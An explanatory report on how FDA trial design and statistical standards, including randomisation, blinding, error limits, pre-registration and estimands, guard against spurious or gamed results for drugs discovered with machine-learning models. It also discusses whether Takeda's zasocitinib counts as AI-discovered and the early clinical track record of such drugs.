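# Regulatory evidence standards for AI-discovered drugs: how clinical trial design guards against gamed or spurious results

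## Drug trials, approval and what "AI-discovered" means

A new medicine reaches the market only after a government agency has judged that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of its evidence comes from clinical trials, in which people take the drug while researchers record what happens to them. The company or institution that runs the trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor. Some sponsors now use machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples, to choose which part of a disease to target or to design the molecule, and a few of the resulting drugs have reached the last stage of human testing. The FDA still has to find out whether each drug helps patients, and a trial can give the wrong answer in several well-known ways.

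### The three phases

Human testing runs in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic* lists the FDA's round figures for each. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people to test safety and dose, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and gives a first sign of whether the drug works; about 33% move on. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with an alternative; 25% to 30% move on. At these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 make it through phase 3. The sponsor then files an application, and FDA staff review the data. They rely most on pivotal trials, which are usually phase 3 trials.

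### A small trial, worked through

A hypothetical trial tests a pill for a rash that sometimes clears without treatment. The sponsor enrols 200 patients, and a computer randomly assigns 100 to get the pill and 100 to get a placebo, which looks the same but has no active ingredient. The placebo patients are the control group, and the random assignment makes this a randomised controlled trial. The trial is also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor names the primary endpoint, the outcome that will determine whether the trial succeeds. In this trial, it is clear skin at week 16.

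At week 16, 45 of the 100 patients on the pill have clear skin, compared with 30 of the 100 on placebo. Without the placebo group, the sponsor could truthfully announce that 45% of patients had clear skin, and nobody could tell that 30% would have had it without the drug.

The gap of 15 percentage points might be due to luck, since more of the patients who were about to recover may have landed in the pill group by chance. If the pill did nothing, a gap of 15 points or more in its favour would still turn up in about 14 of every 1,000 trials, and that proportion, 0.014, is the p-value. The chance that the drug is useless also depends on how plausible the drug was before the trial, though people often misread the p-value as putting that chance at 1.4%.

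A confidence interval describes how large the effect might be. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. For this trial the 95% interval runs from about 2 points to about 28, so the sponsor has fairly good evidence that the pill has an effect but poor evidence of how large it is.

Regulators limit how often a useless drug may pass. This limit on the false-positive rate, or alpha, is usually 2.5%, counting only errors in the drug's favour. The sponsor's trial succeeds if its p-value is below 0.025. If 30 patients on placebo are clear, at least 44 in the pill group must be. Under this rule, about one in forty useless drugs passes even when the trial is honest.

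A trial can also miss a drug that works. Power is the probability that a trial succeeds when the drug has a real effect of a given size. If the pill raises the rate of clear skin from 30% to 45%, a trial with 100 patients per group succeeds only about 59% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes 163 patients per group, and 90% takes 217. This is much of the reason why phase 3 trials are large and expensive, and why small early trials give unreliable results.

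### Spurious results and gamed results

A false favourable result is spurious if it comes from chance or bias, and gamed if somebody made choices in order to produce it.

The one-in-forty false positive comes from chance. Spurious results can also come from bias, which is harder to fix. Suppose the doctors in the rash trial can guess who is on the pill, perhaps because it causes a dry mouth, and tend to count those patients' nearly clear skin as clear. This widens the gap between the groups even if the drug has no effect. Enrolling more patients reduces the risk of a chance result but doesn't remove the bias. With 2,000 patients, the same leniency would produce the same false gap with a far smaller p-value, making the wrong result look more certain.

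Suppose the pill is useless and the sponsor has recorded ten outcomes, such as itching, sleep and clear skin at several dates. After seeing the data, the sponsor games the result by presenting whichever outcome looks best as the main finding, though every number in its report could be accurate. If the ten outcomes varied independently, at least one would pass the 2.5% test in about 22% of such trials. Outcomes in the same patients tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 2.5%.

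Intent is hard to prove, and the line between gaming and honest error is blurred. An analyst who tries several methods in good faith, sees the results, and picks the method that seems most sensible can do as much damage as one who cheats. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Random assignment and blinding deal with much of the bias, but they do little to stop a sponsor from choosing the endpoint after seeing the results. To prevent that, the sponsor has to commit in advance to a plan that outsiders can check.

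Sponsors have strong financial reasons to want favorable trial results. In March 2026 the drug maker Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, up to $2.75 billion, including $115 million upfront, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a vendor's review of the market. Such deals are common in the industry, and the buyer pays most of the money only if the drugs keep advancing.

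### The legal standard

Until 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. That year, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which also required companies to prove that the drug worked. Congress acted because thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Although thalidomide was a safety disaster, the law's most lasting effect was to require proof of benefit.

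Sponsors must supply "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) quotes the statute's definition. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug has the effect its label claims. The law also lets the FDA accept a single such trial together with confirmatory evidence. Meeting the standard does not guarantee approval, because the FDA must also find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

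In its 1998 guidance, the FDA used "efficacy" for the findings of a clinical trial and "effectiveness" for the conclusion the regulator draws.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines "adequate and well-controlled" in 21 CFR 314.126, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*. Under its first paragraph, the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as a disease that changes by itself, the placebo effect and biased observation. All three occur in the rash trial, where some patients recover untreated, some feel better because they are taking a pill, and some doctors see what they hope to see.

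The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 314.126* (2008) then lists seven characteristics of an acceptable trial. First, both the protocol (the plan for the trial) and the report of results must clearly state the trial's objectives and summarize its methods of analysis, so a reviewer can compare the two to see whether the analysis changed. Second, the design must allow a valid comparison with a control, so that the trial yields an estimate of the size of the effect. Third, the sponsor must have adequate assurance that the patients have the disease. Fourth, the sponsor must assign patients to treatment in a way that keeps the groups comparable, usually at random. Fifth, the trial must include measures, mainly blinding, against bias from patients, observers and analysts. Sixth, it must have a well-defined and reliable way to assess how patients respond. Seventh, the analysis must be adequate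 to show what the drug did.

The FDA recognises several controls besides a placebo: other doses of the same drug, no treatment, an active treatment, and historical patients from outside the trial. Better results than those of a randomly assigned control group generally count as strong evidence. Historical patients are a much weaker comparison because they may differ from the trial's patients in ways unrelated to the drug.

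None of the seven characteristics concerns where the molecule came from. A drug found by a neural network faces the same test of effectiveness as one designed by a chemist or found by chance in soil bacteria. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI excludes early discovery from its scope, as IntuitionLabs notes.

### What the models do

Drug developers use models at three main points, years before any of this. The first is choosing a target, the molecule in the body (usually a protein) that the drug will act on. A model searches genetic data, measurements of diseased tissue and published papers for proteins that seem to drive the illness. The second is designing a compound that fits the target. A generative model proposes chemical structures much as a language model proposes text. Insilico used both kinds of model for rentosertib, its drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. PandaOmics picked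 out a protein called TNIK as the target, and Chemistry42 generated and refined the molecule.

Chemists can think of far more molecules than they can make, so they also use models to predict which ones will bind tightly, dissolve, stay in the body long enough and avoid doing harm. Abbas Kazimi, chief executive of the drug discovery company Nimbus Therapeutics, gives an example in *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026). A series of compounds in one Nimbus programme tended to block hERG, a channel that heart muscle needs to keep its rhythm. The team built a custom model of the molecules' acidity in nine days to help design compounds without this problem.

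All of this useful work happens before a patient has taken the drug. A model can predict that a molecule will block TNIK, but the prediction can't show whether blocking TNIK helps someone with scarred lungs. Kazimi, whose company has every reason to promote these tools, writes that their outputs still have to pass laboratory and clinical tests, and that discovery takes up only about the first four years of a decade or more of research and development. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026), Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose the advantage later. That would not be surprising, because phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, and a well-made molecule can pass it while acting on the wrong target. VRG50635, an AI-identified drug that Verge Genomics developed for the nerve disease ALS, went no further than an early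 trial.

### Where the drugs stand, and the quarrel over the label

No AI-discovered drug has full FDA approval as of December 2026. Which one is closest depends on whether zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, counts as AI-discovered. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on 18 November, includes it and puts it first. Zasocitinib has finished its pivotal trials, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). IntuitionLabs leaves it out and puts rentosertib first. Rentosertib is a full stage behind, and its phase 3 trial treated its first patient only in September 2026. The two sources agree on the facts of both programmes.

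"AI-discovered" has no legal definition. A reasonable one is a drug whose target or molecular design came mostly from machine-learning models. Rentosertib qualifies on both counts, but zasocitinib is harder to classify.

The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus discovered it with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, and later sold the programme to Takeda. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024) gives the fullest account of the work. The main tool was free energy perturbation, a physics-based simulation that calculates how changing a molecule affects how strongly it binds. A machine-learning model would instead estimate binding strength from existing measurements.

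The account of the drug's discovery does not mention machine learning. The team first targeted the part of TYK2 that does its chemical work. That site is almost identical in three related enzymes, and existing drugs that hit those enzymes have known safety problems. The chemists drew up 4,000 candidate molecules, scored them by simulation, made 46 and found nine that met their criteria. Then scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb, a rival, published evidence that a drug could block TYK2 far more selectively through a different, regulatory part of the enzyme, and the team switched to that site. It screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds against models of the new site, found three families of hits, and chose one partly because it resembled a structure Bristol Myers Squibb had published. The team had a development candidate within two years of the switch.

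The abstract of the paper that Nimbus's chemists published in 2023 does not mention AI either. The chemists credit "computational physics-based predictions". The abstract is reproduced in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, under RCSB PDB's *Crystal structure of the TYK2 pseudokinase domain in complex with TAK-279* (TAK-279 is zasocitinib's earlier name). Yet Mehrotra, Sano and colleagues (2024), in *Zasocitinib (TAK-279) Displays High Levels of TYK2 Inhibition*, a conference abstract mostly by Takeda staff, wrote that the drug came from "AI-assisted compound design", and their only reference was the 2023 paper. Graham Heap, a Takeda vice president, also told Dermatology Times, in *AI-Driven Chemistry*, that AI had greatly increased the number of compounds the designers could screen.

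Machine learning did play some part in the discovery of zasocitinib, which Nimbus identified in 2020. According to AIAIAI.FYI, which draws on the trade publication PharmaVoice, Nimbus combined physics simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's president of research and development, described that general approach to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025). But he does not want zasocitinib to be called the first AI-approved drug, telling PharmaVoice that this is "not the term I would use". His reluctance deserves some weight because he was one of the chemists on the 2023 paper and his company would gain from the publicity.

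According to the published record, chemists and physics-based methods did most of the design of zasocitinib. Machine learning helped, but nobody has specified how much. Human genetic studies, rather than a model, had already pointed to TYK2 as a target, and Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for its own TYK2 drug in 2022. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some headlines will call it the first AI-designed medicine. Approval would be good evidence that the pill clears psoriasis, but very weak evidence that a machine-learning model can pick a target that matters to patients.

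## Estimating the chance that an AI-selected drug works before its trial

How convincing a successful trial is depends on the drug's prior probability, which is the chance, judged before the trial, that it works. If most drugs of the same kind work, a success is probably real, but if almost none do, it may well be one of the false positives that the 2.5% limit allows. A sponsor can try to estimate the prior probability from the model's own prediction or from the record of earlier drugs that models helped to find. The prediction tends to be too high even when everyone is honest, and the record is short.

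### Why the top-scoring compound disappoints

Suppose a model scores 10,000 compounds for how strongly they block a protein, and chemists make the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the model's errors vary as much as the compounds' true strengths, and that both follow a bell curve. The highest score will then be about 5.4 standard deviations of true strength above the average compound. A score that high usually reflects both a good compound and an error in its favor. Because true strength and error vary equally, each contributes half of the score on average, so the compound's true advantage is about 2.7 standard deviations, half of what the model predicted.

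A drug chosen for its high predicted score will usually perform worse than predicted, an effect called the winner's curse. Its expected true advantage generally equals its predicted advantage multiplied by the model's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this rule for language models that choose among their own proposed improvements, and the same arithmetic applies to molecules. Reliability is 80% when the model's errors are half as large as the true differences, and 20% when they are twice as large.

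The top compound is still a good pick because, at 2.7 units, it beats more than 99% of the library. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers randomised experiments in general, separates choosing the best option from estimating how good it is, and the distinction fits drug discovery well. A chemist choosing which molecule to make next can tolerate inflated scores as long as the ranking is useful, but an executive deciding whether the molecule deserves a $20 million trial needs an accurate estimate.

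A larger library tends to yield a better molecule, but it also increases the overestimate in absolute terms. With a million compounds, the top score rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4, a gap of about 3.5. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes the related point that the bias is greatest when many candidates are close competitors for first place.

The winner's curse can affect even a single candidate if it has to clear a bar. Suppose a new compound is truly worse than the current one by exactly the size of a typical measurement error, and the team keeps it only if it measures better. The team will usually reject it, but when the compound does pass, its measurement overstates its quality by about 1.5 typical errors on average, according to the arithmetic in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. A drug programme has many such bars,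 and every compound that clears them has probably had some luck.

Errors also differ from compound to compound. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an example from education in which six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times the expected share. Small schools have noisier averages, so they are overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Molecules unlike anything in the training data could be overrepresented at the top of a model's list for the same reason. If the model also has a bias, say towards large, greasy molecules, the top-ranked compound will tend to be one the bias favours.

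The standard remedy for inflated top scores is to pull uncertain scores towards the average before ranking them, and many machine-learning methods do something like this automatically. If a model did this perfectly, its predictions would be right on average, even for the top-ranked compound. The other remedy is to take a new laboratory measurement of the chosen compound, because its errors would be unrelated to the errors that led to the compound's selection.

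### Data leakage and findings that don't replicate

To pull a model's scores back by the right amount, developers need to know how large its errors are. They usually estimate this by testing the model on compounds that have measured binding strengths but were left out of its training. If these compounds closely resemble the training compounds, the model looks more accurate than it is, a problem called data leakage.

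Many models of binding strength learn from PDBbind, a public collection of proteins with small molecules attached. *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024) warns that the usual ways of splitting this data into training and test sets leave similar proteins and molecules in both. In 2025, Graber and colleagues showed that CASF, a popular test set of 185 protein–molecule pairs, overlaps heavily with PDBbind, and they built a cleaner split. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that a 2020 method came second on that split, while methods from 2023 and 2024 that were supposed to be better did significantly worse.

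*HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that correlation, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none, drops by 0.10 to 0.20 for several published models on a leak-proof version of the data. In the 10,000-compound example, the correlation between score and truth is 0.71, and reliability is its square, about 50%. If leakage had inflated that correlation by 0.10 to 0.20, a team that had allowed for the winner's curse would expect half the predicted advantage but get only 26% to 37% of it.

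Developers can fix much of this. In *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023), models retrained on a cleaner split of the data generally did much better on a separate, independent data set, so the cleaning improved the models as well as the measurement. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026) reports that a newer open model, Boltz-2, did better than the submitted entries on the 140 protein–molecule pairs in the CASP16 contest. Those pairs involved only two proteins, though, and Niazi also warns that success on old data is an unreliable guide to success on new compounds and that researchers underreport the failures.

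Models that choose drug targets also learn from published findings that often fail to hold up. In 2012 Begley and Ellis reported in *Nature* that scientists at the drug maker Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. Their article didn't list the studies, so outsiders couldn't check the count. For the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, researchers later repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers in public, and in 2021 Errington and colleagues reported that the median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals. This is partly the winner's curse again, because journals prefer striking results. A model that searches thousands of papers for promising proteins will pick up these inflated effects unless its developers know which findings to discount.

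### What the selection does to the trial

None of this raises the false-positive rate of a later randomised trial on new patients. Suppose the winner among the 10,000 compounds is useless. The sponsor recruits patients who had no part in the selection, and a computer randomly assigns them to drug or placebo, so the error that made the model pick the drug can't influence which patients land in which group. The drug has a 2.5% chance of passing, the same as a useless drug picked at random, and this would be true even if the library held ten million compounds.

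The protection disappears when sponsors use the trial's own data to choose what it tests. Suppose a useless drug fails in the full group, and a model then searches the results for the kind of patient who responded. If it tries 20 separate groups of patients, at least one will pass the 2.5% test about 40% of the time. Similarly, if the sponsor tries three doses, keeps the best and counts the same patients again in the final analysis, the luck that made that dose look best carries over into the result. Sponsors may choose a dose partway through a trial, but the analysis has to correct for the choice.

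Reuse of trial data can be harder to spot when a drug has already been tested in patients. A sponsor might train a model on an old trial, have it pick a drug that worked well in that trial, and then offer the same trial as proof. The drug would need a new trial. But a sponsor can safely use data from earlier patients to train a model that predicts who is likely to respond, provided it fixes the model's selection rule before enrolment. The result then applies only to the kind of patients the rule admits.

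If ten useless drugs each go through an honestly run trial, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 22%, so limiting each trial's false-positive rate does not determine how many successful drugs are useless.

### How many successes are false

Take 1,000 drugs and give each one trial with 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate. If 5% of the drugs work, 50 are good and 45 of those succeed. The other 950 are useless, and about 24 of them succeed by luck. That makes 69 successes, of which 35% are false. Writing p for the share of drugs that work, the calculation is:

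False share = alpha × (1 − p) ÷ [alpha × (1 − p) + power × p]

| Drugs that work, out of 1,000 | Real successes | False successes | Share of successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 25 | 73% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 24 | 35% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 23 | 20% |
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 13 | 3% |

The number of false successes changes little over most of the table. What changes is the number of real ones.

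*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a quicker method, which is to convert the prior to odds and multiply them by power divided by alpha. Here the multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.025, or 36. A drug with a 5% chance of working starts at odds of 1 to 19, and a successful trial raises them to 36 to 19, or a 65% chance. A second successful trial would multiply the odds again.

The share of positive results that are false depends heavily on both power and the false-positive rate (alpha). *Creating falseness* considers 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and finds that 36% of positive results are false at 80% power and an alpha of 5%. The table gives 20% for the same prior because its trials are larger and use a stricter alpha. With the rash trial's 100 patients per group and 59% power, the false share in the table's row for a 5% prior would rise from 35% to about 45%.

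The table also averages over barely significant results and overwhelming ones. A p-value right at 0.025 is only about three times as likely from a drug that works as planned as from a useless one, so it multiplies the odds that the drug works by about 3, far less than 36. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* similarly estimates that 26% of results that only just reach significance would be false if half the hypotheses were true, and 76% if a tenth were. A sponsor that reports only "p < 0.025" therefore leaves out important information about how strong the evidence is.

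### If models send many more drugs into trials

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested many existing drugs against the disease, often on thin evidence. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* considers several guesses at the share of tested treatments that really worked, from 0.025% to 3%. Its figures imply about 2,000 randomised trials. If 0.5% of those trials tested a drug that worked, there were ten real successes to find. Even if researchers had found all ten, a 2.5% limit on false positives would have let through about 50 false successes.

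Drug companies choose more carefully than that, but a large number of AI-discovered candidates could have a milder form of the same effect. Suppose that 100 drugs enter phase 3 each year and 30 of them work. The trials produce about 27 real successes and two false ones, so 6% of the successes are false. Now suppose that AI models add 200 candidates, of which only ten work. These produce nine more real successes and about five more false ones, which raises the false share to 15%. Patients also gain nine medicines, so this isn't obviously a bad trade. The false share would stay at 6% if the new candidates were as likely to work as the old ones, and it would fall if they were more likely to work.

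Phase 2 should screen out many of the drugs that don't work. Suppose a phase 2 trial passes 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones. Passing then multiplies the odds that a drug works by 8. If 5% of the drugs entering the trial work, about 30% of those that pass do, and about 6% of their later phase 3 successes will be false. A smaller trial that passes only 40% of working drugs, and still passes 10% of useless ones, multiplies the odds by 4, and the false share after phase 3 doubles to about 12%.

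Phase 2 trials may not keep up with the number of AI-selected drugs. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares phase 2 to a slow toll booth that holds up a Ferrari as long as a Toyota. It cites the investor Bruce Booth, who believes in AI drug discovery but expects a glut of candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problems. The time to enrol patients has already risen from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Sponsors without enough patients to test all their drugs can drop some early, which is harmless if they drop the right ones. They can also run smaller phase 2 trials, but these would be worse at screening out ineffective drugs at a time when sponsors most need that screening.

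### The record so far

For ordinary drugs, the share that moves on from phase 3 gives a rough prior. That share is 25% to 30%, by the FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI lists. If the trials had 90% power and a 2.5% limit on false positives, this would imply that roughly 26% to 31% of the drugs worked and that about 6% or 7% of the successes were false. The estimate is crude because many real trials have less than 90% power, which would make the true share of working drugs higher, and because sponsors sometimes stop a drug for safety or financial reasons.

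Nobody can do even this for AI-discovered drugs, because too few have finished phase 3. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made a first count of the earlier phases in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human testing since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, of the compounds with results, 21 of 24 succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2.

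The definition of "AI-discovered" was broad. It included vaccines, biological drugs, any compound aimed at a target that a model had found, and existing drugs that a model had matched to a new disease. These repurposed drugs have usually been through safety testing in people already, so including them inflates the phase 1 success rate. The count comes from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consulting firm whose clients include drug makers. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen, presents it on the firm's website.

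How good 21 out of 24 is depends on the success rate it is compared with. Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, puts the historical phase 1 rate at about half, and luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the rate is instead 70%, the FDA's round figure, 24 ordinary drugs would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The AI-selected drugs probably have some real advantage, but a smaller one than the usual comparison suggests.

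Four successes in ten phase 2 trials is very weak evidence, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to about 74%. Jayatunga and colleagues themselves called 40% comparable to the historical average. The investment data firm PitchBook reached a more favorable conclusion by comparing it with an industry average of 29%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeated that conclusion under a headline that greatly overstated the evidence, although the article mentions that there were only ten trials. Ten ordinary drugs with a 29% chance each would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

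A newer comparison from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, is better designed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes how analysts compared programmes whose use of AI they had verified, all at small biotech companies, with programmes without AI at companies of the same kind and size. The AI group's phase 1 success rate was 75% over the latest three years, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. Its phase 2 success rate was on par with the comparison group's, and there were too few phase 3 results to analyse. Roland concedes that the AI group is small but gives neither its size nor the comparison group's phase 1 rate, so readers can't work out how much of the advantage might be luck. IQVIA also has a commercial interest. The head of its trial business wrote the Applied Clinical Trials article, which promotes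 AI tools for running trials.

Most of the AI work in IQVIA's group went into designing molecules for known targets, so even a clear advantage in phase 2 would be little evidence of whether models can choose targets. Santoro's explanation for the pattern is that drugs fail either because the molecule is wrong or because the biology behind it is. MRTX1133, a cancer drug from conventional structure-based design, seems to have been the wrong molecule. It bound a mutant form of the protein KRAS very tightly, but its developer ended testing before phase 2 opened. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says the trade press reported that the drug's behaviour in patients' bodies had been highly variable. KRAS itself was a good target. In August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib, which acts on the same family of proteins, after patients with pancreatic cancer lived a median of 13.2 months on it,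 compared with 6.6 months in the comparison group.

Models seem to have cut down on bad molecules, but it is still easy to find programmes at AI companies that failed because of the biology. Santoro recounts that Recursion dropped its lead AI-discovered drug in 2025 after early signs of benefit faded. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped one of its programmes when a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did little. These few examples don't establish a failure rate, and most drugs from any source fail. *Computer-aided drug discovery* likewise warns readers not to treat its table of AI-assisted drugs in trials as evidence that AI improves the odds of success.

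BCG projects that AI will raise the chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market from 5–10% to 9–18%. The starting range is sensible, since *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* puts the figure for all drugs at about 7.9%. But the projection assumes ordinary success rates in phase 3, and Santoro observes that the whole gain comes from the cheap early stage. The projection could be right without changing the table of false successes, because passing phase 1 more often brings more drugs to phase 2 without making any of them more likely to help patients.

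### Is a new AI-chosen target a long shot?

Under the FDA's draft guidance of June 2026, when a sponsor relies on a single highly persuasive trial, the appropriate false-positive limit depends on the drug's pre-trial chance of being effective. If that chance is low, for example because scientists don't understand the disease or how the drug acts on it, the usual one-sided 2.5% threshold "may not adequately limit" false positives. The draft doesn't specify what counts as a low chance or what the stricter limit should be, and it isn't binding.

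A new target for a poorly understood disease closely fits the FDA's example if the main reason to believe in it is that a model chose it. By definition, no approved drug acts on such a target, so no earlier success can raise confidence in it. Zasocitinib, by contrast, acts on TYK2, which was already a proven target.

If a sponsor's model used data on genetics and diseased tissue to select a target, those data should count as evidence for the target, and the sponsor can show them to the FDA directly. The model's score adds to that evidence only if somebody knows how often the model's past top-scoring picks worked, and researchers are far from knowing that.

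A better reply is that the drug has already passed phase 2. A large, well-run phase 2 trial can raise a 5% prior to 30%, at which point the usual limit works reasonably well, but a small trial may not raise it that far. The draft also lets the FDA be flexible about the limit in some settings, and it lists the seriousness of the disease and the lack of other treatments among the factors the agency weighs in a single-trial application. For a fatal disease with a new target, the agency could have good reasons to be both stricter and more lenient.

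If 5% of drugs work, lowering the significance threshold to about 0.5% cuts the share of positive results that are false from 35% to 10%. Keeping 90% power at that threshold requires only about 40% more patients, so the rash trial would need roughly 300 per group instead of 217. The FDA wants sponsors to discuss a single-trial plan with it before the trial begins, which is also the only time the result can't influence either side's argument about the prior.

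## Registering the trial and fixing the analysis in advance

After a sponsor and the FDA agree on how strong the result must be, the sponsor still has dozens of smaller choices to make, such as which patients to count, when to measure them and how to handle those who drop out. It has to write these choices down before the data arrive, somewhere it can't quietly edit them.

### What the sponsor commits to, and when

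A sponsor pre-registers a trial by entering its design in a public database, usually ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. The entry lists the treatments, the planned number of patients, the rules for enrolment, and the primary and secondary endpoints, including when each will be measured. US law requires an entry for most trials of FDA-regulated drugs after phase 1, no later than 21 days after the first patient enrols. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have required registration before the first patient enrols as a condition of publication. In the European Union, a sponsor enters the trial in a common database when it applies for permission to run it, so registration has to come before enrolment, even for phase 1 trials.

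The public entry is short, and two longer documents hold the detail. The first is the protocol, which describes how the trial will run. A sponsor must send the FDA its phase 3 protocol before starting, and any amendment before acting on it, unless patients are in immediate danger. The second is the statistical analysis plan, which specifies the calculations, including which patients to include, how to treat missing measurements and in what order to run the tests. A good plan is specific enough that two statisticians working separately would get the same p-value. Sponsors often finish it while the trial is running, which is fine as long as nobody writing it has seen results by treatment group.

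That condition depends on who holds the treatment codes, the list showing which patient received what. Usually a contractor generates the list and runs the system that assigns numbered bottles to patients. A doctor can open one patient's code in an emergency, and the system logs it. After the last visit, staff correct errors in the data, lock the database and sign off the final plan. The contractor releases the codes only after that.

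Trial plans change, sometimes for good reasons. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of an entry, and both these versions and protocol amendments are dated, so an outsider can check whether a change came before anyone could have known the results. In 2020 the US government's trial of remdesivir for COVID-19 changed its primary endpoint from patients' condition on day 15 to the time they took to recover. Its statisticians proposed the change after 72 patients had enrolled, without knowing who had received the drug. The investigators later published results for both endpoints, and remdesivir beat placebo on each. The result would have deserved much less trust if the team had made the change after learning who had received the drug.

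### The estimand

A plan can name an endpoint and still leave the trial's question vague. Suppose some patients in the rash trial get tired of waiting and use a steroid cream. Five of the 45 patients on the pill whose skin is clear at week 16 used the cream, as did twelve of the 30 clear patients on placebo.

If everyone with clear skin counts as a success, the result is 45% against 30%, a gap of 15 points. This estimates what happens when doctors offer the pill and patients remain free to use other treatments. If using the cream counts as a failure, the result is 40% against 18%, a gap of 22 points. This estimates how often the pill clears skin without the cream. A sponsor could also estimate how large the gap would have been if nobody had used the cream, but that requires assumptions about how the cream users would have fared without it.

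Each of these is an estimand, meaning the exact treatment effect the trial is supposed to estimate. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common standards, set out the idea in its 2019 guideline E9(R1). The sponsor has to specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure (here a difference in percentages) and how it will handle events after treatment starts, such as use of the steroid cream. Both 15 and 22 points are legitimate estimates, but a sponsor that chooses between them after seeing the data will probably choose 22.

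### How loose analysis produces positive results

A useless drug tested in 20 separate subgroups has about a 40% chance of passing the 2.5% test in at least one. If the analyst accepts any p-value below 0.05, whether it favors the drug or the placebo, the chance rises to 64%. This is because the chance that no subgroup produces such a p-value is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%.

Subgroups can also hide a real effect. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found that aspirin clearly saved lives. The investigators then divided the patients by star sign to warn readers about subgroup analyses, and aspirin appeared to slightly harm those born under Gemini or Libra.

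Other choices in the analysis can raise the false-positive rate just as extra subgroups do. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies of effects that did not exist. They let the analyst choose between two outcomes, add participants after a non-significant result, decide whether to adjust for sex, and drop one of three conditions. Together, these common practices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. A published article might report only the final test and mention none of these choices.

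### Sharing out the 2.5%

A sponsor can test several outcomes honestly if it divides the allowed error among them. The simplest way is the Bonferroni method, which divides the error limit by the number of tests. Suppose the sponsor of the rash trial wants to claim benefits on clear skin, itching and sleep. With a limit of 2.5%, each p-value has to be no higher than 0.025 ÷ 3, or about 0.0083. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.011 and 0.030, only clear skin passes.

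The Holm method protects against false positives as well as Bonferroni does, and it can let more results pass. The analyst first compares the smallest p-value, 0.004, with 0.0083 (2.5% ÷ 3). It passes, leaving two tests, so the next limit is 0.0125 (2.5% ÷ 2). Itching passes at 0.011, but sleep, at 0.030, misses the last limit of 0.025. The sponsor can therefore claim two benefits, compared with one under Bonferroni. Sponsors also often rank their endpoints beforehand and test each in order at the full 2.5%, stopping at the first failure.

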